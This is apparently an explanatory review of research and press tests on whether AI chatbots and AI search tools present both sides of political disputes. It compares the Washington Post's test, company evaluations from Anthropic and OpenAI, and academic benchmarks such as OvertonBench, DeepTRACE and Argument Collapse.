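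| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's system prompt | similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without a system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

For the last row, the replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule removes the question about conquering territory for resources, since few Republicans want that either, but it also removes many others. The percentages are consistent with 150 answers per model before the exclusion (five for each of 30 questions) and 95 after it (five for each of 19). If that is right, the 11 discarded questions account for all 14 of Claude's left-only answers without a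 system prompt and for 36 of GPT-5.5's 51.

The exclusion makes sense for studying how models treat current disputes between the parties. But a critic of the Post chose the threshold, and a different one would give different figures. The fairest reading is that GPT-5.5 omits the right-leaning case from between a sixth and a third of its answers when their length isn't limited, and that Claude rarely omits it.

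Few people ask a chatbot to answer within 30 words, as the Post did, so its percentages are a poor estimate of what users normally see. Still, two sides do fit within that limit. The resident could be told in 24 words: "Supporters say new apartments add homes and slow rent growth. Opponents say they crowd streets and schools and take decisions away from current residents." Gemini gave a similar two-sided answer nearly every time. The limit shows what a model keeps when it has to leave most things out, and GPT-5.5 usually kept the left-leaning case. This could matter to people who read only the first lines of an answer, though the Post did not test that.

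For GPT-5.5, removing the word limit lowered the left-only share by about 18 points, and removing the remaining instructions lowered it by another 28. When the replication tested the sentences of the prompt separately, the one about the essay title seemed to matter more than the one about reading level. An essay usually argues for one position, so the word "essay" may have led the models to do the same. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because the differences between these versions were within the margin of error.

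Earlier research had found this kind of instability. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports a test of eleven models with 30 variations of the prompt. The variations significantly changed the measured political bias, and restricting the form of the answer made the output unpredictable. Testing without a system prompt also differs from ordinary use, because Claude.ai adds its own prompt, which asks for multiple perspectives, and chatbots may draw on web searches or earlier conversations.

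Including the opposing case is also a weak test, since an answer can mention an argument and then dismiss it. One reader of the replication objected that a model could always present both sides and still always recommend the left-wing policy. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* partly addresses this with a second round of scoring, which checked the answers on live disputes for any preference between the sides. About 73% of GPT-5.5's answers favoured the left-leaning arguments at least slightly, although only 21% failed to present the right-leaning ones in substance. About 30% of Claude's answers leaned left, and all of them gave the right-leaning case real consideration.

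Some of that lean may come from the questions. One was whether the government should decide what colleges teach or whether academic freedom should prevail, and few conservatives would say they oppose academic freedom. The replication therefore also scored the overall position of each answer, considering its evidence, framing and recommendations. By this measure, 67% of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, most of them moderately, and 11% of all its answers were solidly left. 81% of Claude's answers favoured neither side and 16% were centre-left.

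### Whether readers notice a slant

The Post took its questions from the 2025 study by Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that the researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Members of the public then compared the anonymous answers head to head. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments.

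On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. On average, participants' ratings of models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The researchers repeated the exercise with the models available in late summer 2025, and Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on the research, that participants saw Grok as the most left-leaning. Democrats still saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models the essay compares.

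Republicans and Democrats both saw a slant. This agreement is useful evidence, because if only Republicans had seen one, their own politics might have explained it.

An answer often seems slanted because it leaves out an argument. When the researchers asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolition promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable. As Harrison points out, the reply mentioned neither victims' families nor the possibility of deterrence, and participants judged it left-leaning. But readers can notice an omission only if they already know the argument or see it somewhere else. The participants could compare two answers, which made omissions easier to spot. An ordinary user sees only one answer, and users who know the least about a dispute are the least likely to notice what it leaves out.

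This may be one reason why the public's ratings do not always match the Post's count. Gemini did best in both, but DeepSeek's results differed widely. Participants in 2025 rated its models as close to neutral, while the Post found in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers. DeepSeek had released a new model in between, and the Post's instructions encouraged one-sided answers, so it is unclear from these two results how much of the difference is due to readers overlooking omissions.

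Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested a short instruction telling the models to be neutral. It significantly reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans. Participants were more satisfied with the neutral answers and more likely to trust them. On the death penalty, a Google model given the instruction produced strong arguments for both sides and a note that the states remain divided.

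It is less clear how much of the improvement came from added arguments. The neutral answers also used words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance" more often. An answer that calls zoning a complex issue with strong feelings on both sides sounds neutral, but it doesn't tell the resident why her neighbours object. Ratings of slant cannot show whether an answer gave a fuller account or only took a more careful tone. Even so, the experiment shows that a sentence or two of instructions can change how one-sided a model's answers are.

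### Even-handed answers and two-sided answers

Anthropic's Paired Prompts test, published in November 2025, measures how well a model serves people on opposite sides. Each of its 1,350 pairs consists of two requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as one to argue for Republican health policy and one to argue for Democratic health policy. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

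A grader model, a language model that scores another model's answers, then reads both answers. For even-handedness, it compares their depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The grader also checks whether each answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, either by presenting them or through qualifications such as "however" and "although". Finally, it checks whether the model refused the request. The table shows the results for even-handedness and opposing perspectives.

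| Model, November 2025 | Even-handedness | Answers acknowledging opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The scores for even-handedness and opposing perspectives are largely unrelated. Gemini had the highest score for even-handedness and one of the two lowest for opposing perspectives. Meta's Llama 4 was much less even-handed than Gemini but acknowledged the other side more often.

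An answer is two-sided if it gives arguments from at least two sides, whatever the model writes for anyone else. Even-handedness depends on how a pair of answers compare, so a pair can be even-handed when neither answer is two-sided. If a resident and her neighbour on the other side of a debate each got an equally good one-sided essay, the pair would earn full marks for even-handedness. Two-sided essays can also be uneven, for example if both mention the other side but hers has five developed arguments and his has two vague ones.

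The 46% and 35% are hard to interpret. They probably make Claude look more one-sided than it is, because many of the requests called for one side. A user who asks for a persuasive essay or a joke may not want the opposing case in it, and OpenAI's rules make an exception for such requests. Anthropic's figures are averages over all the tasks, so they do not measure how often Claude leaves out the other side when someone asks an open question. However, the measure sets a low bar for acknowledging a perspective. An essay arguing for apartments that begins "Although some residents have concerns" might pass without explaining any of those concerns.

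The comparison between companies may also favor Claude, because Anthropic ran its own models with the Claude.ai system prompt but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic first published a figure of 28% for Sonnet 4.5 on opposing perspectives and corrected it to 35% eleven days later.

Newer Claude models have continued to score high on even-handedness. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In May it published a system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4.8, which described the model's even-handedness as comparable to that of Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 was also statistically more likely to include opposing perspectives and refused least often of the three models compared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September shows that the company still used the 1,350 pairs for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos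 5.1. Even-handedness scores are now so close to the maximum that they cannot show much further improvement, so whether an answer includes the other side is now the more informative measure.

Opus 4.8 thus did about as well as a model that had scored 95% for even-handedness, and a month later the Post found that 43% of its answers were left-only. Both results can be accurate. In most of Anthropic's pairs the user indicates a side, and the model only has to help each side equally well. The Post asked open questions, which show what a model includes when the user has not indicated a side. A model that tends to favour one side by default may still argue very well for the other on request, but a user who does not know that the other side has a case will not think to ask for it.

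### OpenAI's five axes

In an October 2025 evaluation, OpenAI examined single answers and counted a missing perspective as a fault. The company wrote roughly 500 prompts, five versions for each of 100 topics. The neutral version on immigration asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. Two others lean mildly liberal or conservative, and the last two use emotionally charged language, such as a claim that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 thinking then graded each answer for five kinds of bias that OpenAI had defined.

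The grader combines these into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst-case scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The rubric is so strict that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

OpenAI's models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but moderate bias on charged ones, especially strongly charged liberal prompts. When answers were biased by OpenAI's own standard, asymmetric coverage, such as omitting a side, was one of the three most common forms. The other two were stating opinions as the model's own and amplifying the user's slant.

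The score does not measure how often answers leave out the opposing case. An average of 0.1 could come from many answers that cover one side slightly too thinly or from a few that omit it. The score also counts faults unrelated to coverage, so a model could lower its score by giving fewer opinions while leaving out just as many arguments.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes responses on unrelated subjects, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, almost 1% of the political responses could still show signs of bias. The estimate also depends on what score counts as a sign of bias, since ordinary answers score above zero.

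OpenAI's estimate is compatible with the Post's 80%. OpenAI estimated how rarely bias appears across all uses of ChatGPT, with answers of any length, while the Post measured how a later model handled a short list of political disputes in 30-word answers. The resident's question about zoning falls between these cases. It concerns a contested policy, so an omission is more likely than in ordinary use, but the answer will be long enough to include her neighbours' reasons.

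### Language models as graders

Both companies use language models to grade the answers, since people could not read thousands of them for every new release. Anthropic checked whether its results depended on the choice of grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on the even-handedness of 92% of the pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

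The company also correlated the scores that different graders gave to the models. Scores from two of the graders, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, had a correlation of 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for opposing perspectives. These two graders agreed least on opposing perspectives, the measure that matters most for two-sided answers. The correlations are rough because they cover only six models.

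Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded answers to a sample of 250 prompts. Its even-handedness grades differed most from Claude's for Llama 4, so the company read those answers. GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, without doing what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs down. In the LessWrong replication, by contrast, Claude Fable 5 was more lenient than GPT-5.6 Sol, labelling some answers as containing both sides although they gave right-leaning ideas little credence. A reported share of two-sided answers therefore depends on how much of an argument the grader requires.

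Agreement between graders can also mislead, because two models trained on similar text may overlook the same argument and agree that nothing is missing. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges. He argues that a model with a political slant may be unable to detect it, and in his research the models' ratings of slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans. He adds that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade themselves.

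Hall's last point is about legitimacy and would hold even if the grades were accurate. His point about divergence is more serious for companies that want to know how the public sees their models than for a count of arguments, because whether an answer mentions a particular argument is partly a factual matter. Readers are better judges of whether the answer feels fair, but they may not know what it left out. A sensible test would have a model count the arguments and people check the count. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a small check of this kind, in which its author labelled 30 answers without seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's labels and agreed with all of them.

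### AI search and research tools

OpenAI's evaluation left out answers that draw on a web search. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public tools to check whether a tool that reads many pages finds more than one side. Its results are as of 27 August 2025. Some of the tools were search engines that write a short answer with citations. Others were "deep research" tools, which run a series of searches and then write a long report.

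The researchers took 168 debate questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that sets out arguments on contentious issues. The questions lean towards one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model divided each answer into separate statements and labelled each statement as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one agreeing and one disagreeing statement.

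By this definition, most of the answers were one-sided. The search engines' rates of one-sided answers ranged from roughly 50% to 80%, with Perplexity the highest at over 83%. The table gives the results for the research tools and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. Its last two columns are averages that also include 135 questions from specialists on other subjects.

| Tool, August 2025 | One-sided answers | Statements per answer | Statements relevant to the question |
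|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 141.6 | 87.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% | 52.7 | 45.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 30.1 | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 34.9 | 41.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 23.9 | 12.4% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 36.7 | 13.2% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues consider 40% or more problematic, and every tool in the table exceeds that. The definition is also lenient, because a report with 140 statements for a ban and one against it counts as two-sided. Some of the answers that passed must therefore have been very lopsided.

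The definition is strict in one respect, because an answer made up entirely of neutral statements also counts as one-sided. This may explain part of the result for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Multiplying the last two columns gives only about five relevant statements per answer for Copilot and three for Gemini, compared with more than 120 for GPT-5 Deep Research. An answer with so few relevant statements has little room to cover both sides. The researchers also counted overconfident answers, meaning those that were both one-sided and written in strongly confident language, and found none from Copilot Think Deeper, whose one-sided answers sounded cautious.

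Giving a model more space than the Post's 30-word limit helped in the replication, but space alone is not enough. More than half of GPT-5's very long research reports still contained nothing against the slant of the question. Among the search engines, Perplexity's wrote the longest answers, at almost 19 statements each, and was the most one-sided. Citations are not enough either, because a tool can cite a source for every claim and still use only sources that agree with the user.

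The wording of the question is probably the main reason. A person who asks why bottled water should be banned has asked for the reasons in favour, and GPT-5 Deep Research answered that question with a report that mostly supported a ban. When the researchers asked why bottled water should *not* be banned, its report mostly opposed a ban, citing safe drinking water, jobs and students switching to sugary drinks. A test based on paired prompts might well rate these two reports as even-handed, even though each reader would see mostly one side.

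Whether a one-sided answer is a fault depends on what the user wanted. Someone preparing for a debate may be happy with one. But people also ask leading questions out of habit, or because they have heard only one side. They would gain most from a sentence on what opponents think, and a research tool that has already read dozens of pages could easily add it. DeepTRACE's rates are also not directly comparable with the Post's, because DeepTRACE used leading questions and the Post's questions named both options. This may be one reason Gemini did so badly in DeepTRACE and so well in the Post's test. DeepTRACE also tested a different Gemini product with an older model.

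Another limitation is that the one-sidedness figures depend on a language model's sorting of statements into agreement and disagreement, and the researchers report no comparison of that sorting with human judgements. They did compare the model's judgements with people's on two other tasks. The correlation was 0.72 for how confident an answer was and 0.62 for whether a source supported a statement.

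More recent audits of current products are scarce, and the one with the most alarming figure is hard to use. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) described a study by the company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Of their answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. The 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, so an answer with balanced arguments but a poor source falls into the same group as one that omits half the dispute.

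## Which of the opponents' arguments are included and which are lost

An answer can name both sides of a dispute and still give a poor account of one of them. Suppose a chatbot tells the resident that opponents of apartments "have concerns about traffic and neighbourhood character". A test like the Washington Post's would probably count this as two-sided, but the resident wouldn't learn why the opponents might be right. Her neighbours may have more specific reasons, for example that the street's sewer already backs up in heavy rain, or that the plan would replace two old buildings where rents are low.

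Researchers measure this kind of loss by comparing what models write with a list of views or arguments that people actually have. They have built such lists by surveying the public, collecting published essays, hiring a professional debater and downloading comments on federal regulations. They found large gaps in each comparison, although some matter less than the scores suggest.

### Whether people find their own view in an answer

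In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked people directly whether an answer represented them. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, measures how close an answer comes to covering every reasonable view, a goal called Overton pluralism. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions they chose, 15 were political and came from the list the Post later used, and 45 were about values in everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

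Each participant took three of the questions. For each one, they wrote a short statement of their own view and rated answers from eight language models from 1 to 5 on how well each represented their perspective. They also marked at least ten other participants' statements as agree, disagree or neutral.

The researchers used these votes to put people who voted alike into the same group, so that each group stood for one view. They did this with an adapted version of the algorithm behind Polis, an online platform for public discussion. The groups seem to reflect real differences, since on average participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group but only 49% of those from other groups.

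An answer covers a view if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4, meaning that it mostly represents them. The coverage of model *M* on question *x* is

coverage(*M*, *x*) = (number of views in *W(x)* that *M(x)* covers) ÷ (number of views in *W(x)*)

where *M(x)* is the model's answer and *W(x)* is the set of reasonable views. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, with a maximum of 1.

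On gun control, for example, the participants formed six groups. Suppose an answer satisfies only the people who want stricter laws and those who accept some regulation but affirm gun rights. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by the number of people who hold it. The first group had 61% of the participants and the second about 5%, so the weighted score is 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores, and the other seven models' answers satisfied none of the six groups.

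Over all 60 questions, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so a typical answer failed to represent about 60% of the views. They scored lower on the 15 political questions, between 0.22 and 0.36. If a view counted as covered whenever any of the eight answers represented it, the score would rise only to 0.69.

The results for the death penalty show why these figures need careful reading.

| Model | Views covered, out of nine | Participants who held those views |
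|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 | 3% |

About 60 people answered each question, so 3% is about two people. Claude's answer covered two "views" that each belonged to a single participant. The unweighted score counts such a view as much as one that twenty people share, so the weighted score is a better guide to how many users would find their view missing.

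The weighted scores are higher, averaging 0.48, but seven of the eight models scored below 0.52, the score for a set of answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. The rating question may also lower the scores, since someone who reads a fair two-sided answer might give it a 3 because only half of it describes their view. If many participants did this, the threshold penalises the kind of answer that Anthropic and OpenAI ask for, and the real coverage is higher than 0.4. The researchers found that the ranking of the models was fairly stable at thresholds down to 3.6, but this does not show whether the scores are too low overall.

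For three newer models, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would rate the answers to the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all eleven models. Gemini 3 Pro's score is surprising because a slightly later Gemini included both sides in 93% of its answers in the Post's test. Some of the difference may come from prediction errors, since the predicted score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.10 too high. But both results can be right, because an answer can pass the Post's test with one cautious sentence per side, and the people on each side may not recognise their own reasons in those sentences.

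Poole-Dayan and colleagues similarly note that an answer can seem neutral because it is generic. Among the seven models they could compare, those with higher coverage tended to be the ones the public had judged more slanted. The correlation was moderate (−0.41), and seven models are too few to establish a trade-off.

### Different models, the same arguments

OvertonBench measures how many people feel left out, but not which arguments would have satisfied them. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines the arguments themselves. It uses 1,039 essays from 195 debates in the New York Times series Room for Debate, in which several invited writers answered the same question in about 350 words each, and 448 longer essays from 61 forums in the magazine Boston Review. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) then wrote 23,381 essays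 on the same questions.

The researchers used a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, to extract one main argument (the overall claim the essay defends) and a list of supporting arguments from each essay. The same model then compared pairs of arguments within a debate and labelled them equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Either of the first two labels counted as a match. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs by hand, and each agreed with the model on whether there was a match in 93% of them.

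An argument is unique if nothing else in its group matches it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so it would be unfair to compare nine writers directly with five models. The researchers therefore calculated the share of arguments that would be unique, on average, in a random sample of *m* arguments from a group *G*:

*Uₘ(G)* = (1 ÷ |*G*|) × Σ [ C(|*G*| − 1 − *dᵢ*, *m* − 1) ÷ C(|*G*| − 1, *m* − 1) ]

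Here |*G*| is the number of arguments in the group, *dᵢ* is the number of matches for argument *i*, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The sum runs over every argument in the group.

Suppose a group has ten arguments and the sample size is five. If an argument with one match is in the sample, there are C(9, 4) = 126 ways to choose the other four. The match is left out in C(8, 4) = 70 of these, so the argument has a 70/126, or 56%, chance of appearing unique. With three matches the chance falls to 15/126, or 12%, and with none it is 100%. If six of the ten arguments have no match and the other four form two matching pairs, the unique rate for the group is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.56) ÷ 10, or 82%.

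In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the five models'. The models' figure uses one representative argument from each model, so a model's argument almost always matched one from another company's model. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this. Others wrote about hand washing, advertising and religious ritual. In the longer Boston Review essays, 78.6% of human arguments and 18.4% of model arguments were unique.

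The human figure probably overstates how varied ordinary opinion is. Editors who organise a debate presumably invite people who will say different things, and nine randomly chosen Americans would repeat each other more often. But the choice of writers cannot explain why the models agree so closely with each other. Of the models' arguments, 77% matched a human argument in the same debate.

Unlike an essay, the overview the resident requests from the chatbot can give several main arguments, so the essays' supporting arguments may be a better guide to what she would read. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. This comparison covers only 16 of the New York Times debates, but the gap was similar in 16 Boston Review forums (42.2% compared with 16.3%).

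The models' supporting arguments were also less specific. Human writers cited the damage from Hurricane Sandy as evidence of poor flood protection, or called for bicycle lanes with a physical barrier between them and cars. Models were more likely to begin with "Research indicates" and name no study, or to propose making crime laboratories independent of the police. Using the same supporting argument for opposite positions does little to explain why people disagree, and the models did this about twice as often as people did (12.7% against 6.5%) in 26 debates that had strongly worded essays on both sides.

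Training may encourage this. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators. Two were reward models, which learn from human preferences and score answers during training. All six evaluators tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones, and the two reward models did so in 66% to 75% of the debates. This fits Sorensen and colleagues' objection that training on human ratings pulls a model towards an average preference. It is not proof, since some arguments may be common because they are good.

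### What asking for variety recovers, misses and invents

A user who suspects that arguments are missing can ask for more. To test whether this works, Kim and colleagues asked each model to write a set of essays on a question and to vary the central claims and supporting arguments as widely as possible. The essays became more varied, and the share of a model's main arguments that were unique within its set now ranged from 45% (GPT) to 82% (Gemini).

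The models' sets typically included only about half of the distinct human arguments, from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini. Gemini's essays were far more varied than Claude's but included only slightly more of them.

Together, the five models found 98% of the arguments that several human writers had made, but only 68% of those that a single writer had made. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence in Washington, none of the models argued that visas for skilled workers displace Americans, or that technology companies lobby much as other innovative industries do. All five made an argument that none of the human writers had made, that the arrival of technology workers in government was a necessary corrective that improved public services.

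Between 40% and 52% of the models' main arguments in the New York Times debates had no human match. The models may not have invented all of these, because each debate had only about five writers, and many people outside it may well hold a view that none of the five expressed. But if a chatbot gives the resident an objection that nobody in her city holds, she may prepare for the wrong argument at the council meeting.

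Coverage alone does not detect this problem. In their survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, pair it with a second measure, validity. If *H* is the set of views that people support and *A* is the set of views in the answer, then

coverage = |*A* ∩ *H*| ÷ |*H*|

validity = |*A* ∩ *H*| ÷ |*A*|

Coverage is the share of people's views that an answer includes, and validity is the share of the views in the answer that people actually hold. Suppose people hold eight views and a model lists eight, four of which are real. Both measures are 50%, which is close to what Kim and colleagues found when they asked for variety. If the model lists twenty views and six are real, coverage rises to 75% but validity drops to 30%. The longer list looks more pluralistic, but readers can't tell which six views are real.

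Both measures depend on who supplies *H*. OvertonBench and another benchmark, PluralEval, take it from human judgements about views, while *Argument Collapse* takes it from writers chosen by editors. The same argument could therefore count as valid under one list but unsupported under another. Wu and Bodhwani add that researchers need to remove repetitions, or a model could get credit for stating one view several times.

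### The arguments most likely to disappear

The comments people send to regulators are one of the best records of their arguments about government policy. US federal agencies publish proposed rules, invite public comments, and must consider them before finalising a rule. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026. They gave language models proposed rules, asked how each should change, and compared the models' suggestions with the real comments.

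Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched something a person had written. The models criticised the proposals broadly but in general terms, and their feedback lacked specific details, citations and arguments from personal experience. Most models also reflected some groups' views more than others', overlapping with up to 68% of the claims from government commenters but as little as 26% of those from labour unions. Having the models adopt the persona of a particular kind of commenter did not remove the imbalance.

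Some of this loss is hard to avoid. A model that has read only a proposed rule cannot report what a nurse saw on her ward, and it would be dishonest to make up an experience for her. It can report real accounts if it searches the right sources for them. The other omissions are harder to excuse, because the specific arguments that models tend to leave out sometimes change a policy. About 30% of commenters brought specialised knowledge, and agencies sometimes used it. Of the comments that the researchers linked to revised provisions, 11% had their wording taken directly into the final rule, as did 26% of those linked to newly added provisions.

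Models also underrepresent minority views when the text they are summarising includes them. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions for public deliberation. Every model represented the opinions of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than the rest. The text included these opinions, so ignorance cannot explain the gap. Limited space is a more likely reason, because a summary has to compress 1,000 opinions and common points are the safest to keep.

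The same pattern appears outside politics. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared book reviews by people and by models. Some models came close to covering the full range of perspectives, but rarer perspectives appeared less often than in the human reviews. A political lean in the training text is therefore unlikely to fully explain the missing arguments.

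### Telling one view from another

To represent the opposing case well, a model has to recognise when two statements make the same argument and when they only sound alike. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *PERSPECTRA*. They took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website that arranges debates into points for and against, and had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion in five ways in the style of Reddit comments. Twelve models and a human comparison group then did three tasks. The second task has two scores, one for finding the exact opinion and one for finding the right side.

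| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a passage | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Match a passage to the exact opinion it expresses | 85.4% | 90.6% |
| Match it to an opinion on the right side | 95.0% | 94.3% |
| Tell whether a mixed passage is mostly for or against | 76.4% | 85.6% |

The best model was as good as people at recognising which side a passage supported, but somewhat worse at recognising which argument it made. For example, models confused the claim that trophy hunting pays for conservation with the claim that it benefits local communities. Such errors could easily make an account of the opposing case incomplete, because a model can identify the side correctly and still replace its argument with a similar one.

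The models also tended to split one opinion into several. On the passages where all twelve models gave the wrong count, 72% of the answers were too high. If a model makes the same mistake when it writes, the resident might read five objections to apartments (traffic, parking, congestion, crowded streets and busy junctions) that amount to one. The answer would look thorough but omit the objection about the sewer.

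On the last task, models often misread passages that begin by conceding a point. Of the 34 passages that every model misjudged, 20 acknowledged one side and then argued for the other. Tests that use a grader model may have the same problem, because an answer that concedes a point before rejecting it is easy to mistake for a balanced one.

These results probably understate what current models can do, because the best known of the twelve models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. A more lasting problem is that there may often be no single right answer to how many views a text contains. People counted the opinions correctly only 44% of the time, and their average error was no smaller than that of the best models. OvertonBench and *Argument Collapse* both depend on dividing opinion into distinct views, so small differences between their scores mean very little.

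### Whether an answer should include every argument

One objection to all these measures is that not every opinion is a good argument. OvertonBench does not check whether a group's view rests on false beliefs, and Kim and colleagues say they measured the diversity of arguments, not their quality or accuracy. A score of 1 is therefore not a sensible target, since an answer that satisfied all nine groups on the death penalty could be worse than one that carefully explained the three strongest cases.

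*DOCKET* suggests that the models often leave out specific and well-informed arguments, so the objection that weaker arguments can be omitted does not seem to excuse them. The evaluators in *Argument Collapse* preferred common arguments even when they were scoring quality. Popularity is also a reason to include some weak arguments. If half of the resident's neighbours believe that apartments raise crime, she needs to know that they believe it, as well as what the evidence shows.

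A second objection is that a short answer has to leave some arguments out. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, tested how much of the loss comes from length. They used 243 key points on 28 topics, written by a professional debater, with similar numbers for and against. Eight models answered a neutral question on each topic at several lengths, from 50 words to 1,000, and once without a limit. For every key point, a grader model recorded whether the answer asserted it, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. Coverage in this study is the share of key points that an answer asserts.

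Coverage rose with the word limit for every model, so space matters. But no model covered more than 58.4% of the key points, even with 1,000 words. The topics average fewer than nine key points each, which leaves more than 100 words per point. Some of the missing points may have appeared in the answers as arguments to dismiss, but that would not make the account much fairer.

All eight models favoured libertarian arguments on social questions and left-wing arguments on economic ones. They asserted more of these arguments, kept more of them in short answers and gave them more words. Lack of space alone would not explain this, because it would remove about the same number of arguments from both sides. The debater's list had slightly more points on the favoured sides, so the researchers compared each model's lean with that of the list. Individual answers could still favour the other side. In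 a 200-word answer about capital punishment, for example, Grok 4 raised arguments for abolition only to dismiss them.

A short answer has to leave out some arguments, which justifies a low score but not a lopsided selection. Even in 50 words, an assistant can mention that other arguments exist, so the user knows to ask for them.

### Training models to cover more views

Developers could also reward models during training for covering more views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) did this with small open models in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. Each training question came with a list of reference views. The model wrote a list of perspectives and then a summary, and a separate program compared the perspectives with the reference views. It paired a perspective with a reference view only if each was the other's closest match, so one vague sentence could not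 get credit for covering several views.

The reward for an answer *a* had three parts:

*R(a)* = *α*₁ × coverage + *α*₂ × uniqueness + format bonus

Coverage is the share of reference views that match at least one of the model's perspectives. Uniqueness is the share of the model's perspectives that remain after the program merges near-duplicates. For example, if there are eight reference views and the model lists six perspectives that match four of them, coverage is 4/8. If two of the six perspectives are near-duplicates of each other, uniqueness is 5/6. The researchers gave coverage five times the weight of uniqueness. During training, the model wrote several answers to each question, and the answers with above-average rewards became more likely.

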